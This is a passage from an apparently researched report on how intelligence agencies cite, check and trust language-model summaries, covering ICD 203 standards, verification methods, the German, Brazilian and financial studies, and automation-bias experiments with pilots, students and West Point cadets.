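Pangea Research interprets the standard as treating AI tools as sources, much like human informants with their own access and reliability. This is sensible for disclosure, but it risks overcounting the evidence. If an assessment's endnotes list three reports and a model's summary of those reports, a hurried reader may count four sources. The summary contains no new observations, so it should not make anyone more confident in the assessment. Analysts can avoid the confusion by citing the raw reports as evidence and naming the model separately as the tool that processed them.

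The standard's title refers to open and commercial sources, so the standard does not clearly apply to a model that summarizes secret intercepts. However, ICD 505, the agencies' general AI policy, has separate rules on labelling and traceability. The standard's future is uncertain. An archived list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still shows it under ICD 206 but includes a notice that the agencies' policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

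### Measuring whether the citations hold up

A citation can have every required field and still point to a passage that doesn't support the statement. Researchers use two measures to test a model's citations:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support. If a summary makes 10 statements and the citations fully support 8, recall is 8 / 10, or 0.80.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. If the same summary has 12 citations and 9 are relevant, precision is 9 / 12, or 0.75.

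Unlike the precision and recall in the lawsuit study, these measures compare a model's statements with its own references.

In the example, two statements lack full support, and three citations either waste the analyst's time or make a claim look better supported than it is. A model can improve one score while worsening the other. If it attaches five passages to every sentence, it is more likely to include the right one, but the analyst must also read the other four. If it cites sources only for the statements that are easiest to support, its citations may all be correct even though most of the text has none.

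Intelligence agencies need graders to apply the word "fully" strictly, because a strict grader catches lost qualifiers. Suppose the model cites the March report for "Soldiers are assembling drones at the Marev tile works." A lenient grader might accept the citation because the report is about soldiers, drones and that building. A strict grader would reject it because the report said only that soldiers "may have" assembled drones there during the winter.

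Vectara's hallucination rates are at most a rough guide to how well models would trace statements to intelligence reports, because its tests used ordinary articles and did not examine citations. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force unit poses the research question of how to verify that a model's output is objective and traceable to its underlying sources, as the analytic standards in ICD 203 require. Agencies that want an answer will have to test models on their own kinds of reports, with graders who can read the original sources.

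A summary could score perfectly on both measures and still have three of the Marev problems. The measures don't penalize a summary for omitting the families or distinguish a reliable informant from an untested one, and they count three citations to reports that repeat the same informant as three successes.

### Correct citations to sources the model did not use

A citation can fully support a statement and still misrepresent where the model got it. For example, a model may have learned from a news article in its training data that the army once rented the Marev tile works. It writes this, then cites a retrieved report that happens to mention the same thing. The citation scores well on both measures, although the model would have written the sentence without the report.

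A model can cite a passage that did not influence what it wrote. It produces citations in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may add a reference simply because the reference fits the sentence. A tester can check for this by removing the cited passage, or changing a detail in it, and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same and no other retrieved passage supports it, the model probably relied on something else.

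It matters which source the model used when a source turns out to be bad, though an analyst who only wants to know whether the statement is true may not care. An agency that learns an informant invented his reports has to find every assessment that relied on them. If the model took a claim from the informant's report but cited a more respectable document that made the same claim, a search for citations to the informant would miss that assessment. The hidden source also affects the Bayes calculation, because the news article in the training data and the retrieved report may both go back to one person.

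### When models summarize earlier summaries

Provenance usually disappears gradually. In March, the Marev informant's report goes into a brigade's daily summary. A headquarters copies the item into its weekly digest, and a partner service quotes the digest in a note. When the analyst searches in May, the software can find four documents with different titles, dates and issuing offices. A model might accurately cite the digest and the partner's note. Neither citation would show that the story started with the informant's cousin, and the two services would appear to agree.

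Language models make this worse mainly by making summaries easier to produce. Staff who once wrote one digest a week can now generate one for every meeting, and if the agency stores these digests alongside the raw reports, later searches will retrieve them as evidence. Small losses also add up over successive rewritings. If each one kept the note on the informant's reliability 90% of the time, the note would survive four rewritings only about 66% of the time.

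Hughes and colleagues warn that uncertainty can compound when one model's output becomes another's input. They also describe a feedback loop, in which a biased model influences what an agency collects next and then becomes more confident when it processes the results. In the Marev case, staff might send a surveillance aircraft because a summary described the building as a workshop. The aircraft's operators would log each passing truck as "activity at the workshop", and the next summary would cite those logs. The truck sightings are new, but the word "workshop" came from the first summary, so the logs only appear to confirm it.

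Secrecy also removes provenance, as it did long before AI. ICD 206 allows agencies to modify or delete sourcing details when they prepare a less classified copy of an assessment. This protects informants, but a reader in another agency may then be unable to tell whether two reports come from the same person. If the documents do not contain that link, a language model cannot restore it.

### How far links, identifiers and labels help

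**Stored links** let a reader open the source and compare it with the statement. ICS 206-01, as quoted by Pangea Research, favours "the most stable and permanent location" of the data. When a data supplier did not create the information, the citation should also give its original owner or creator, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. Agencies may not always be able to find this out, and ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) requires only "reasonable efforts" to determine the original source of commercial data. A link can confirm that a document contains a claim, but not that the claim is true or that another document is independent of it.

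Document identifiers are more reliable than links because they can still work after files move. Under ICD 206, an unclassified identifier can remain in a downgraded copy after the rest of the endnote is removed. If every summary keeps the identifiers of the reports it draws on, software can trace each summary to those reports and detect when two summaries rely on the same one. It cannot detect when two reports come from the same informant, because each report has its own identifier.

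Labeling every later report with a code for the original source would fix that. But even a meaningless code would let a spy with access to the files group an informant's reports and work out who could have known everything in them. An agency could instead keep the codes in a restricted system that shows analysts only whether two reports share a source. That would give a model's user the one fact the Bayes calculation needs while revealing much less about the informant.

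**Content labels** mark a text as AI-generated. A search tool can use them to rank raw reports above machine summaries or to exclude those summaries from the evidence. The label is easily lost when someone pastes a sentence into a new document. It also shows only whether AI generated the text, and a human-written digest can repeat a source's story just as badly.

### How much to tell decision-makers

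A minister with ten minutes to read cannot follow a chain of identifiers. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, therefore commissioned a study of how analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning insights derived wholly or partly from machine learning, including language models. Over seven months in 2023 and 2024, Hughes and colleagues at CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the literature, held interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. The exercise was about election security and used results from a fictional AI classifier.

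The officials were much more sceptical of the AI's findings than they would normally be of other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to determine why. They considered its findings a good reason to investigate further, but not enough on their own to justify high-stakes action.

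Technical detail helped some officials but made it harder for others to take part. A minority asked how developers had trained and tested the system. Those with more expertise led the conversation, and less technical colleagues dropped out of parts of it. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

Hughes and colleagues concluded that analysts need not disclose every use of AI. If a tool played only a minor part, such as helping to corroborate a source, mentioning it could distract readers or lead them to give the tool too much weight. Disclosure matters more when a key judgement depends on the AI's output, because an error there could invalidate the whole assessment. Participants generally agreed that a simple statement of AI use would be enough in most final products. The analyst remains responsible for examining technical measures, such as error rates, and for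 reflecting any doubts in the judgement.

To make this manageable, the study proposes that analysts condense the technical measures into two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then combine those into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help them choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and write the accompanying statement of analytical confidence, which covers the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Readers who want more detail could request a technical annex.

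The proposal suits a classifier that sorts posts into genuine and fake, because testers can count its mistakes. It suits a language model less well, because no overall rating will show that a summary dropped a crucial "may" or that three reports came from one informant. A decision-maker would learn more from "this rests on one untested source" than from a score for the software. The exercise is also weak evidence about language models, since the imaginary system was not one. The officials may also have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching.

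The study also recommends standard terms for AI-related doubts, training for analysts and decision-makers, optional expert briefings before major decisions, and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems. In response, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said the UK Government would "carefully consider the findings".

Public guidance has since made only partial progress. In March 2025 the UK government published two short documents from the office that sets standards for British intelligence assessment. *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) requires analysts to reference their products fully so that others can audit them. The other, a guide to uncertainty, sets out the Probability Yardstick and ratings of high, moderate or low confidence, which depend partly on the quality of the information. A judgement based on one informant should therefore get a lower rating than one based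 on three. But the guide does not mention AI, so it contains neither the standard terms nor the threshold for disclosure that the study recommended. The agencies may have adopted both internally.

Training also remains an issue. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues that many analysts still lack the understanding to judge what AI tools are doing. It distinguishes work that analysts could in principle do themselves, only more slowly, from findings that they could not have reached unaided. A summary of four reports is the first kind, and an analyst with working citations can redo it by hand. A pattern that a model detects across a million phone records is much harder to trace, because an endnote can identify the records and the model, but no single passage contains the pattern.

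## How analysts check a model's output

Citations and saved prompts let an analyst check a model's text, but the analyst also needs to know what to look for. For US agencies, most of the criteria are in ICD 203. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the directive to a law that Congress passed in 2004, after a badly wrong estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote the paper at Harvard's Belfer Center.

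### The nine standards

The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards. An assessment should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements
3. separate the underlying intelligence from assumptions and judgements
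4. analyse alternatives
5. be relevant to its readers and address implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how its judgements compare with earlier ones
8. make accurate judgements
9. use visual material where it helps

Each agency must also run a program that evaluates its products against these standards. ODNI wrote the standards for human authors, and the text does not mention AI. An analyst can still apply the first four directly to a model's draft.

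To check sourcing, the analyst opens the report behind each statement and checks that it supports the statement and that the draft tells readers how reliable the report is. In a fictional example, a draft might say, with a correct endnote, that "a source" reported drone assembly at the Marev tile works, but omit that the source was untested and was repeating what a cousin had said. Models also tend to present copies of one report as several sources.

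**Uncertainty.** ICD 203 gives analysts two sets of probability terms and strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
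| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The analyst compares every probability word in the draft with the wording of its source, then looks for sentences that need such a word but lack one, such as "The workshop remains operational." Models raise certainty more often than they lower it, so most of the discrepancies will be claims that the draft states more confidently than the source does.

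Analysts need to take extra care with reports from allies, because countries use different scales to match words to probabilities. In the Marev calculation, one good report raised the analyst's belief to 43%, which is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the NATO scale, on which 43% is an "even chance". A model that copies the word from an allied report into an American draft therefore changes the probability it conveys.

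ODNI also forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Models are worse at expressing confidence than likelihood. Human drafts are an imperfect benchmark. One author in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, has written and edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework.

**Evidence and judgement.** The analyst marks each sentence as something a source reported, an assumption or a conclusion. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team that watches a suspected spy run red lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street. A summary that says only that the suspect drove "evasively" replaces the observations with an interpretation. To meet the standard, a tool would have to report the facts in the source's own words, label the interpretation and cite a basis for it. It would also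 need to revise the interpretation if a later report showed that someone else was driving. The Marev summary made the same error when it described two covered trucks as "military truck activity".

**Alternatives.** The draft should name plausible rival explanations and the signs that would point to each. Models tend to follow the explanation implied by the question and to understate conflicts between sources. A model asked for alternatives will produce some, but they may be padding. McMahon would require the tool to explain why each one is weaker than the main judgement. A useful alternative for Marev is that the building is now a shelter, because the analyst can search for evidence of that.

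A draft can meet all four standards and still be wrong. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, which describes itself as the first empirical study of the ICD 203 criteria, warns that the assumption that they promote good analysis is untested. Agencies that grade a model only by these standards would measure the form of its work more than its accuracy.

### Opening every source, or only some

Opening every cited source is the simplest method. Analysts can find invented references, dropped qualifiers and mistaken identities this way, including cases where the model has confused one Doran with another. They cannot use it to find a report that the search missed, to identify a false report that the model summarized accurately, or to tell that sources share an origin if the documents don't show it.

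For long drafts, an analyst may check a random sample of statements instead. If a share *e* of the statements is false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen statements are all true is:

> (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of a model's statements are false, an analyst who checks 20 statements will find no errors 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false statement, the analyst has to check 59.

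| False statements | Chance that 20 checks find none | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |

Twenty clean checks are therefore weak reassurance. By the same 95% standard, they cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 14%.

The formula assumes a large pool of statements, such as a month of summaries. If a single draft has 40 statements and two are false, a random check of 20 misses both 24% of the time. The formula also assumes that the checker recognizes every false statement. A checker who recognizes only four in five false statements would need 74 checks instead of 59.

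Sampling is more useful to an agency measuring a tool's accuracy than to an analyst vouching for one document. A sample that finds an error shows that the draft has a problem, but not where any other errors are. For a single draft, it is better for the analyst to check every statement that a key judgement depends on and sample the rest. Neither approach finds omissions, because both check only the statements in the draft.

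### Writing a judgement before reading the model's

Before reading the model's output, an analyst can read some of the raw reports and write down a provisional judgement, its probability and the most important evidence. If the model's version differs, the analyst knows where to look. This method is more likely to expose an omission because the analyst's reading does not depend on the model's search. Someone who had browsed the Marev files might have found the families in the old kiln.

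The method is weak when the two versions agree. Ellison, in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, warns that results that match expectations get less scrutiny. If the analyst and the model both started from the same slanted question, their agreement is little evidence that the answer is right. The method also uses some of the reading time the model was supposed to save.

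IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) describes a research program to build AI software that reviews analysts' drafts. The software would point to overlooked evidence and help weigh rival explanations. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, planned almost four years of development, with a separate team to test whether the software improved reports. Because the analyst writes first, the first draft contains none of the model's wording, although the model can still influence the analyst through the evidence it picks.

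### Asking a second model

A second model can compare a draft with its sources in seconds, and it will catch many slips that the first model made by chance. How much protection it gives depends on whether the two models fail on the same cases. Suppose each gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the analyst investigates only when they disagree. The chance that both are wrong is:

> p² + r × p × (1 − p)

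Here *p* is each model's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *p* is 10%, both models are wrong 1% of the time when *r* is 0 and 5.5% of the time when *r* is 0.5. When *r* is 1, both are wrong 10% of the time, so the second model adds no protection.

Different models are likely to make some of the same errors because developers train them on much of the same public text, which contains the same false stories and little information about obscure towns. Developers also use similar methods to teach models what people like to read, and they sometimes train one model on another's output. The experiments described earlier are consistent with this. Most of the models that paraphrased radiology reports made them sound more certain, and leading models from four competing companies all gave smaller estimates when the user wanted to show that hospital prices had not risen.

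Two models given the same material also share its errors. If both receive only the three Marev reports that the first search found, neither can mention the families. A second model is more useful when it runs its own search, is given a neutral question and is not given the first model's conclusion.

Asking the same model to review its own work requires even fewer resources. Palmieri and colleagues describe a system that checks its drafts for political balance and factual consistency before finishing them. These checks measurably improved reports on topics prone to bias. But a model that misread a source the first time may misread it again.

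### Testing one claim at a time

Splitting a sentence into its separate claims prevents a reader from approving all of it after finding support for only half. "Major Doran of the 4th Brigade has arranged a delivery of drone parts" contains at least three claims: that the man in the call is Major Doran, that he arranged a delivery, and that the parts are for drones. The intercept does not fully support any of them, because the caller only hears from someone else that "the parts" will arrive on Friday.

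*AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) automates this approach for scientific and technical intelligence, in which analysts judge whether reported advances in technology are real. The system reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object. It grades the evidence for the claim on five levels, from experimental data down to bare assertion, and then checks the claim against the document it came from, other sources, and business records and news. Sources with overlapping authors or employers get less weight, to avoid counting one source several times.

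Du and colleagues tested AutoVerifier on a paper in which researchers reported that a quantum computer had solved certain problems faster than conventional methods. AutoVerifier gathered 11 sources and extracted 20 claims. It rated 6 as fully supported by the paper's own evidence, 8 as partly supported, 3 as overclaims and 3 as neutral or descriptive. A reported 80-fold speedup was a single extreme case, and the typical gain was five to seven times. The timing also left out about two seconds of preparation, roughly as long as the longest reported run. All four supporting papers came from the company that sells the method, and both independent evaluations contradicted the claim.

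The result is impressive for a team with no expertise in quantum computing, but it is one demonstration. Du and colleagues did not measure how often the system makes mistakes or compare it with analysts, so their conclusion that it can "reliably evaluate" new technologies goes beyond their evidence. The test case was also favourable, because critics had already published detailed rebuttals for the system to find, and no such rebuttals would exist for a secret informant's report.

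Evidence from financial regulation suggests that claim-by-claim checking can help people as well as software. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning (2026)* tested a tool that looks for companies exaggerating their use of AI. Fourteen regulatory analysts used either standard tools alone or standard tools plus reports that set out the evidence for each claim. Those with the reports detected 28 percentage points more of the true cases and finished 43% faster, with no significant difference in false alarms. The experiment was small, and its reporting seems inconsistent. The paper states that 92.9% of the analysts who had the reports found them useful, which is 13 out of 14, but only some of the 14 should have had them.

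An analyst who splits a draft into separate claims and checks each one can still miss that the draft is misleading. Every claim can be true while the draft leaves something out or implies a cause that no source reports.

### Review by a colleague

A colleague may know that "the old kiln" is the tile works, or ask why nobody has considered a shelter. Reviewers who see only the draft can do little more than judge whether it is coherent, which fluent machine text usually is. To check more than that, they need the sources and preferably the prompt.

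A second reader also finds different faults. In *Generative AI for Analysts (2025)*, a study of financial analysts, Xue, Zhang and Zhu had two students check a language model's output on the same 198 segments of text. One student passed 157 and the other 182. The combined accuracy rate was 73%, or 145 segments, which implies that at least one student objected to 53 segments but both objected to only 4. Either each student missed most of the errors the other caught, or they disagreed about what counts as an error. Either way, one reviewer's approval is less informative than it seems.

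In *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US research group, urges managers to speed up review by automating parts of the analytic workflow, and describes the review process as having "a heavy amount of human redundancy". Some of that repetition is waste, but if reviewers overlap as little as the two students did, some of it is needed to catch errors.

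### What controlled studies have measured

In the most relevant experiment, from Germany, Nitzl and colleagues gave 29 soldiers, most or all of them on a master's course in intelligence, 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer factual and analytical questions, citing a source for each answer, and 5 minutes to judge how likely various statements were. Fourteen soldiers, chosen at random, had a tool with AI search and summaries based on a language model, plus automatic labelling of names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, and their answers were the standard for scoring.

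The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for those without. Their probability judgements were also somewhat closer to the experts', differing by an average of 0.85 steps on a five-point scale, compared with 1.04. They were no more confident in their judgements than those without AI.

The advantage was mostly on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference on questions that needed longer, more argued answers. In their own tests, the summaries also tended to add too much general knowledge from the model's training. The experiment shows that a language model can help analysts under time pressure. It does not show that analysts can check a model's output, because the researchers did not plant errors or count how many the soldiers caught. One of the four researchers works for Aleph Alpha,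 a German AI company.

A pilot in Brazil has so far tested a model-based system and analysts separately. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, gave the system and four air force image analysts the same ten-question test on a manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average and the system took 7.1. The system scored 8 out of 10, which the paper reports as matching the human score. A comparison in which analysts use the system is planned.

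A larger study, of financial analysts, had less encouraging results. Xue and colleagues used the data company FactSet's 2023 launch of an AI platform as a natural experiment. Reports by analysts who adopted the platform drew on 40% more distinct sources and covered 34% more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. The analysts struggled to combine the extra information, especially when they were busy. Forecasting company earnings differs from tracking missile movements, but the pattern fits the German result, in which AI helped people find facts more than it helped them reason from them.

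### Does checking use up the time saved?

A model saves time only if the reading it replaces takes longer than the checks it creates:

> time saved = reading avoided − (number of checks × minutes per check)

The German experts spent an average of 3 hours 49 minutes on the Khan Shaykhun task. Suppose a model could do the whole task instantly, and an analyst needed three minutes to open a source, find the passage and compare it with the model's claim. The 59 checks from the sampling table would then take 2 hours 57 minutes, more than three quarters of the time saved. This total depends heavily on the assumed three minutes per check. If each citation opened at the right passage and a check took one minute, the total would be under an hour.

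For short reports, checking a model's summary can take more time than the summary saves. Reading the four Marev reports takes about a minute, far less than checking the summary's claims. Models save the most time when the reports are long, numerous or in a foreign language, but checking is also hardest in those cases.

The financial regulators worked faster when evidence was laid out claim by claim, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering (2026)* found that ChatGPT did not significantly change how long people took to inspect software specifications, and it reports a negative effect on the inspection. The design of the tool may explain part of the difference. Claims are less work to check when the tool puts the source passage next to each one, whereas a tool that offers only another opinion adds to what the reader has to check.

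Analysts may not spend the time a model saves them on checking its output. A manager who sees a two-day report finished in an afternoon may ask for more reports instead.

### Proposals that have not been tested

The US Air Force's 55th Wing has asked how to verify that language models comply with ICD 203, but it has not published a method or results. Its intelligence office also wrote on Air University's website that nobody would trust a human analyst who invented sources or gave different answers to identical questions.

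An apparently newer version, Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, lists two student papers from 2025. One tested how well ChatGPT and DeepSeek categorized the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60% of cases, and DeepSeek in 53%. The other paper recommends retrieval-augmented generation, but recommends delaying wide deployment until researchers have dealt with its cost, data and security problems. As Air University describes them, neither paper measures compliance with ICD 203.

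*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation (2021)* offers a starting point by adapting the nine standards to AI systems and rating each from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). It predates the current generation of language models and grades a system as a whole. Its ratings could help an agency choose between products, but an analyst could not use them to tell whether a particular summary is right.

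The Princeton thesis *Trust but Verify* argues that intelligence work differs from ordinary LLM use in more than its stakes, and it proposes design principles for cases where models' typical behavior conflicts with what that work requires. Its monitoring system demonstrates those principles but does not test how well analysts check the results.

McMahon proposes changing ICD 203 to say that analysts who use generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon also recommends a standing working group on AI and the standards, and an exercise in which one committee imagines how agencies will use an AI tool and another works out how it could cause an intelligence failure. McMahon recommends an experiment to test whether a tool can meet the standards on evidence and alternatives, but does not report one.

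The new wording would make responsibility clearer, but McMahon deliberately limits it to assessments and judgements, not the processing of data beforehand. An analyst could form a fully independent judgement from the Marev summary and still wrongly conclude that a workshop is located where families are sleeping.

### The dispute over machine drafts

Some practitioners would keep models out of finished intelligence altogether. Barnes (2026), a retired CIA officer and tradecraft instructor, discusses their use in *Language Machines*, a review of the scholar Leif Weatherby's book of the same name in the March 2026 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He accepts models for brainstorming and for challenging assumptions, but calls relying on them for conclusions "professional malpractice". Analysts learn to judge a source by asking who wrote it and why, and a model has no motive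 to examine. They also have to show their reasoning so that others can check it, but nobody can fully trace how a model reached its output. Barnes doubts that better engineering will fix this.

Reviewers can check a model's draft against the sources without seeing how the model reasoned, as they do with a colleague's draft. This weakens the argument about hidden reasoning. But reviewers can also ask a colleague how they reached a judgement and expect the answer to bear some relation to what happened. They have less reason to expect this of a model, because its explanation of its own output is also generated text.

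*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence (2024)*, an earlier article in the same journal, raises the more practical objection that generative AI works best with ample, reliable data, while intelligence services usually work with conflicting fragments of information. The German experiment gives this some support, since the benefit of AI faded as the answers became more complex.

An associate professor at National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence staff, took a middle position in the journal in June 2026. On this view a model does more than carry out tasks. It influences how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider, so by the time they review a conclusion, the model may already have shaped it. The article makes five recommendations:

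- separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts
- require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and other structured techniques that keep human thinking central
- use several models alongside human judgement, so that analysts do not all converge on the same answers
- train analysts in the limits of AI, including its overconfidence
- keep audit logs, validate outputs and investigate when AI-derived judgements lead to mistakes

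Recording machine errors would do most to fill the gap in evidence, because agencies could then learn which checks catch them. Using several models will help less than it seems to if their errors are correlated. The recommendations also don't specify how much checking is enough.

Supporters expect AI to improve analysis as well as speed it up. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, in The Cipher Brief, argues that models can update forecasts continuously as reports arrive, which human analysts cannot do at scale. Analysts would then spend their time setting questions, examining sources and deciding how much weight the model gives to events. In *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, Dover also sees the job shifting, toward finding the machine's errors. But Dover warns that even sophisticated systems remain highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries.

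Both camps appeal to Sherman Kent, the historian who shaped the CIA's approach to analysis. Barnes cites Kent's demand for reasoning that others can audit. *The Cipher Brief's Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* cites his view that analysis is useless if it arrives too late, and criticizes ICD 203 for listing relevance to decision-makers only fifth. CIA director John Ratcliffe has sided with speed. In prepared remarks from June 2026 (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*), he said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology and would correct course along the way.

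The experiments so far offer more support for using models to find facts and point to the source, where analysts can quickly check the claim and spot a mistake, than for using them to weigh conflicting evidence. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers", which are to help draft key judgements, would do some of both.

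## When people trust a machine's advice too much or too little

Checks work only if people carry them out, and how carefully they do so depends on how much they trust the tool. Psychologists have studied two ways this trust goes wrong, mostly among pilots. People may trust a machine too much, which is called automation bias, or reject its advice even when the advice is good, which is called algorithm aversion.

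*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, describes two forms of automation bias. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The fictional summary that misidentified the Marev tile works as a drone workshop can lead to both. An analyst who repeats its claim that Major Doran arranged a delivery of drone parts makes an error of commission, and one who doesn't look for civilians in the building because the summary mentions none makes an error of omission.

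Algorithm aversion, or trusting a machine's advice too little, can also lead to deaths. Suppose the tool had found the report about displaced families and warned of them, but a targeting officer had dismissed the warning as a software fault. The strike would still go ahead.

### An aid that improved the score and created new errors

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer aid. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students each kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong.

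The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events, leaving six unannounced and giving a wrong instruction on the other six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

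Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, has fuller counts that let us work out where the errors came from. The table gives the average number of errors per student.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 5.0 | 16.1 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 3.9 | 0 |
| All 100 | 11.3 | 16.3 |

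Overall, the students did better with the aid, but more than half of their remaining errors fell on the 12 events where it failed. Students without an aid handled those events almost perfectly. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the errors are. An agency might accept it for sorting routine reports but refuse it for target nominations, where one wrong instruction could matter more than a dozen missed details.

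The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so people can doubt a tool and follow its bad advice anyway.

### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that accepting the machine's answer saves the work of checking a gauge or opening a source. Skitka and her co-researchers also compared the computer to a teammate. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, and they feel less responsible for a shared task. In Skitka's data, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

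People may also treat a computer as an authority that knows better than they do. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give the example of the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers were thieves than that the software was wrong.

Time pressure makes shortcuts more tempting. It can also make them unavoidable, because a person with one minute to decide cannot spend three minutes opening a source.

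A machine's good record also lowers its users' vigilance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked every source for a month and found nothing wrong will understandably start to see checking as a waste of time. In 2016, Tesla's then president tested the company's driver-assistance system and wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in messages and calls.

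Trust can also carry over from one system to the next. At least one driving study found that people who first used a more capable system extended their trust in it to other systems, including ones that might be less capable. Analysts used to Claude in the Maven Smart System could likewise trust its replacement too much, especially if the interface looks the same.

With language models, readers can also judge by the quality of the prose. They often take clear, orderly writing as a sign of careful work, and among human authors it tends to be. But the quality of a model's writing can differ from the quality of its work, as it did in the blind comparison of summaries by Liu and colleagues. Polished text therefore probably raises trust beyond what the content deserves, but the experiments described here used gauges, alarms and aircraft, so they cannot measure this effect.

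### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The older studies used small groups of students and pilots. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer and, except in some rounds, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice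 was right.

They expected that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who knew a little would trust it too readily, and people who knew a lot would fall in between. Beginners in many fields overrate what they know, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. The results roughly fitted these expectations. The chance that a participant switched answers after AI advice was 20% among those with the least AI background, rose to 25% among those with more, and fell to 16% among those with the most.

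Those figures count every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure who relies on AI advice but not whether they rely on it too much. Someone who cannot tell one wing from another may be sensible to take advice, and an expert who refuses it may be stubborn. Participants also switched about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and slightly less often if they had done well in practice.

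### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

The later study measured errors directly. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Their main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could confirm the right answer by looking at the picture.

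| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which they switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

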